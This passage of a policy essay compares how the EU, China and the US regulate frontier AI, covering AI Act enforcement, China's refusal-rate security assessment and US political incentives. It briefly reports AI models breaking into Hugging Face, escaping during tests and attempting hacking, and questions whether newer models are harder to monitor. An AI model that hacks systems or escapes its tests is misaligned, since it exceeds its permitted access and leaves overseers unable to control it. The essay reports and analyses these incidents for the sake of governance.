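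During the year of waiting, the duties alone gave officials little power. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed governments in the spring of 2026, the Commission had no right to examine it. OpenAI offered access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* took this as a sign that European regulators depended on companies volunteering. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

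Since August 2 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for its own tests, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, far more than under any American state AI safety law.

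The office has far fewer people than its powers might suggest. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives the Commission's own figure for its AI safety unit as over 40, most with technical backgrounds. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

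So far, enforcement has consisted of increasingly pointed requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the EU's AI Office sent the first formal ones on August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them a week later and says they went to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November the Commission asked both companies for more, including how they had changed their security and whether new models were getting harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing'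 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, though the Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

A gap in the Act's text may matter more than the number of staff. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly, but lawyers doubt that the Act reaches that far. California's law has a similar gap. Officials in both places now understand the problem, but the laws still limit what they can do because legislators did not foresee it when drafting them.

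The EU has also delayed other parts of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery, which other safety laws already cover, from August 2027 to August 2028. The omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It did not postpone the enforcement powers over frontier developers.

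Either a lack of knowledge or a lack of political will could explain the delay. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national authority would be its point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August. But in 2025 the heads of dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the EU was increasingly worried about falling behind economically.

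The AI Act shows that a government can impose binding duties on frontier developers before it can test their models. This may have been easier because most of those developers are American. France, Germany and Italy hesitated when European companies had more at stake. In November 2023 they proposed replacing the binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The three governments had about as much technical information as the governments that disagreed with them. The negotiators kept binding rules but made them lighter for all but the largest models.

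A group of nonprofits, legislators and researchers has since asked EU leaders to use every power in the Act, up to removing models from the market (letter summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies say about their computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The EU had the will to pass the Act, but its limited ability to verify companies' claims matters more now that there is a law to enforce.

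### China

In China, companies usually have to satisfy the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, a company prepares at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The standard's list of risks includes subversion of state power, discrimination, and violations of copyright and privacy. Because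 these tests measure which questions a model refuses, a model with a perfect score could still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

The rules do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Model 2 could escape them too. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, attempted hacking in British and American tests, which suggests that strict control over content does not guarantee control over dangerous abilities.

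Beijing is willing to confront its technology companies. In November 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to start. In the first months of a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, the internet regulator dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products. CERRE describes China's private firms as effectively subordinate to the state's objectives.

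Officials also know about the larger dangers. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to make weapons, but it is not binding. The most likely explanation for the gap is a difference in priorities, since the government has long experience of policing speech and strong reasons to do it, but wants AI to spread through the economy quickly. "Political will" is therefore too simple a term if it covers all kinds of control, because a government can be very willing to control what a chatbot says about its leaders and much less willing to slow the development of a model that can hack.

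### The United States

The best evidence that rules can change while knowledge stays the same comes from the United States. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the requirement even though federal scientists knew as much about AI as they had the day before.

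California has imposed binding duties on frontier AI developers and Congress has not, even though the federal government has a testing body that California can't match. If lack of knowledge were the obstacle, we would expect the reverse. But the contrast reflects institutions as well as political will, because a state legislature with a large one-party majority can pass a bill much more easily than a divided Congress.

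Congress also has proposals before it. On September 24 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Over the summer the White House was also reportedly considering an independent regulator for AI models, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). Neither had become law by early December.

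### What voters want and what they vote on

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. If legislators followed majority opinion, the United States would probably have a federal law by now.

A politician has to consider how many votes an issue will change. Suppose 70 percent of voters want stricter AI rules, and one in 50 of them would switch candidates over it. The other 30 percent oppose stricter rules, and one in ten of them would switch, perhaps because their jobs depend on a data centre or an AI company. A politician who supports stricter rules then gains the votes of 1.4 percent of the electorate and loses those of 3 percent.

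The 2026 midterm elections suggest that AI is beginning to change votes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The surveys don't show how many votes a rule on frontier models would win. Someone who votes against a candidate because a data centre raised their electricity bill, which a safety law would not lower, may have no opinion on safety testing. People also tend to name many reasons for their vote when given a list. The surveys are better evidence that being close to AI companies has become a political risk than that voters will reward any particular safety law.

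### Rivalry and dependence

President Trump's statements about AI changed too often in the autumn of 2026 for growing knowledge to explain the shifts. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

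Trump's audience may explain his statements better than a growing concern about the danger, which would fit the first three but fits the fourth less well. Voters worried about AI hear that guardrails are acceptable, while foreign governments that might regulate American companies hear that they are not. Trump seems to have kept enough room to support a mild law or oppose a strict one.

The fear of losing to China is a serious argument, but how much a rule would shrink the American lead depends on what the rule does. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. A 30-day review before each release would cut the lead in released models to seven months, and the lead would stay at seven as long as companies kept training the next model during the review. A rule that slowed American research by 10 percent would shrink the lead by 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in under seven years.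 Politicians who cite China against both kinds of rule are treating the small, fixed delay from a review as if it kept growing.

Rivalry can also make a government stricter. It was the official reason for the export order against Anthropic in June, and CERRE finds that the race with China has moved American federal policy closer to the Chinese model of state influence over the whole industry. Fear of China therefore explains why Washington would rather control who gets American AI than impose safety duties that might slow it down, but not why Washington would leave companies alone altogether.

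Investment also gives companies leverage. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, write that a country that depends on technology companies may avoid strict oversight because they could leave or threaten to. Britain is exposed to this pressure. In September 2025, American technology companies pledged to invest £31 billion there, mostly in AI infrastructure. Singh and Reuel also stress that companies depend on countries for chips, electricity and government contracts. The United States has more of this leverage than any other country because the leading companies, their staff and most of their computing power are already there. Dependence is therefore a good explanation for Britain's caution about strict oversight, but a much weaker one for America's.

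### Why companies ask for rules

The people best placed to know about the danger have been asking governments to act. In the summer, for example, the head of Google DeepMind called for a dedicated body to oversee frontier AI. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, argues that industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation, and that when they do, the debate about whether government should act ought to be over.

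Baird is too quick to treat such requests as unusual. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to regulate tobacco, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company. Philip Morris's rivals called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. Public health groups also supported the bill, for their own reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and the churchgoers who both benefited from laws against selling alcohol on Sundays.

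An AI company that sincerely fears the AI race also has a commercial reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because it would lose ground if it slowed down alone. Asking which motive is the real one would therefore not be very useful.

A more useful question is whether a company supports specific rules that would hurt its business. Chesterman writes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals in practice. That is now a little too harsh on the leading developers, since Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. But neither measure requires much of these companies beyond what they already do. Anthropic's statement in June that government should be able to block unsafe models was more convincing, because the government had just taken two of Anthropic's models offline. Support for a bill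 that let outsiders halt a company's internal training runs would be an even better test, because a halt would hurt the company immediately.

If companies' warnings are even partly sincere, Congress cannot plausibly say it was never told about the danger, but it has some grounds for saying that nobody has told it exactly what to require. General calls for regulation leave legislators to choose between licences, audits and limits on training, and the companies disagree about these options with one another and sometimes with their own earlier positions.

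### How far four cases can go

A simple comparison of the four governments can't show whether knowledge or will is the obstacle, because they also differ in how many frontier companies they have at home, how easily they can pass a law, how much they depend on foreign models and how they see the race with China. With four cases and at least six differences, several explanations will fit the table equally well.

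Knowledge and will also affect each other. Rishi Sunak's government set up Britain's testing institute because it was already worried about AI, so the institute's expertise is partly a result of political will. Knowledge can create will too. Burnham's warning in November drew on his conversations with the institute, and without the institute he might not have put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

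Still, Britain's case shows that expertise is not enough to produce binding rules, and the EU's shows that a government can pass them without much expertise. The cases are weaker evidence on whether a government can enforce such rules well without expertise, because the EU has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

A better test would change what governments know without changing what they want. Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise with other countries could provide one by accident. Suppose 40 governments ask for help, but the institute can take on only 20 in the first year and chooses them by lottery. Apart from chance differences, the chosen governments and those on the waiting list should be similar in their politics and their ties to AI companies. Two years later, researchers could check whether the chosen governments' officials had learned more, for instance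 by asking officials from both groups to find flaws planted in a test model. If the chosen officials had learned a lot but their governments were no more likely than those on the waiting list to adopt or enforce rules, ignorance would look like a minor obstacle.

Forty countries is a small sample. If ten of the chosen governments and four of those on the waiting list adopted binding duties, the difference would be borderline statistically significant. Most of the 40 would also have no frontier developer of their own, so the result might not apply to the US government.

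A larger experiment in Brazil found that information can change policy. Jonas Hjort and colleagues, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), gave randomly chosen mayors evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. But the letters were cheap and no powerful industry opposed them, so information may well have a smaller effect on AI rules.

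Close elections could test whether political will is the obstacle, because they change what legislators want without changing the knowledge available to them. American states have more than 7,000 legislative seats, and a few hundred votes decide many of the races. Researchers could look at races between a candidate who promised stricter AI rules and one who did not, and compare the districts where the first narrowly won with those where the first narrowly lost. The two groups of districts should be much alike, and legislators in the same state have access to the same experts. If the narrow winners who had promised stricter rules voted for them much more often than the other narrow winners did, political will would be a large part of the obstacle. If both groups voted much the same way, a better explanation would be something they had in common, such as party pressure or uncertainty about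 what a good rule would look like.
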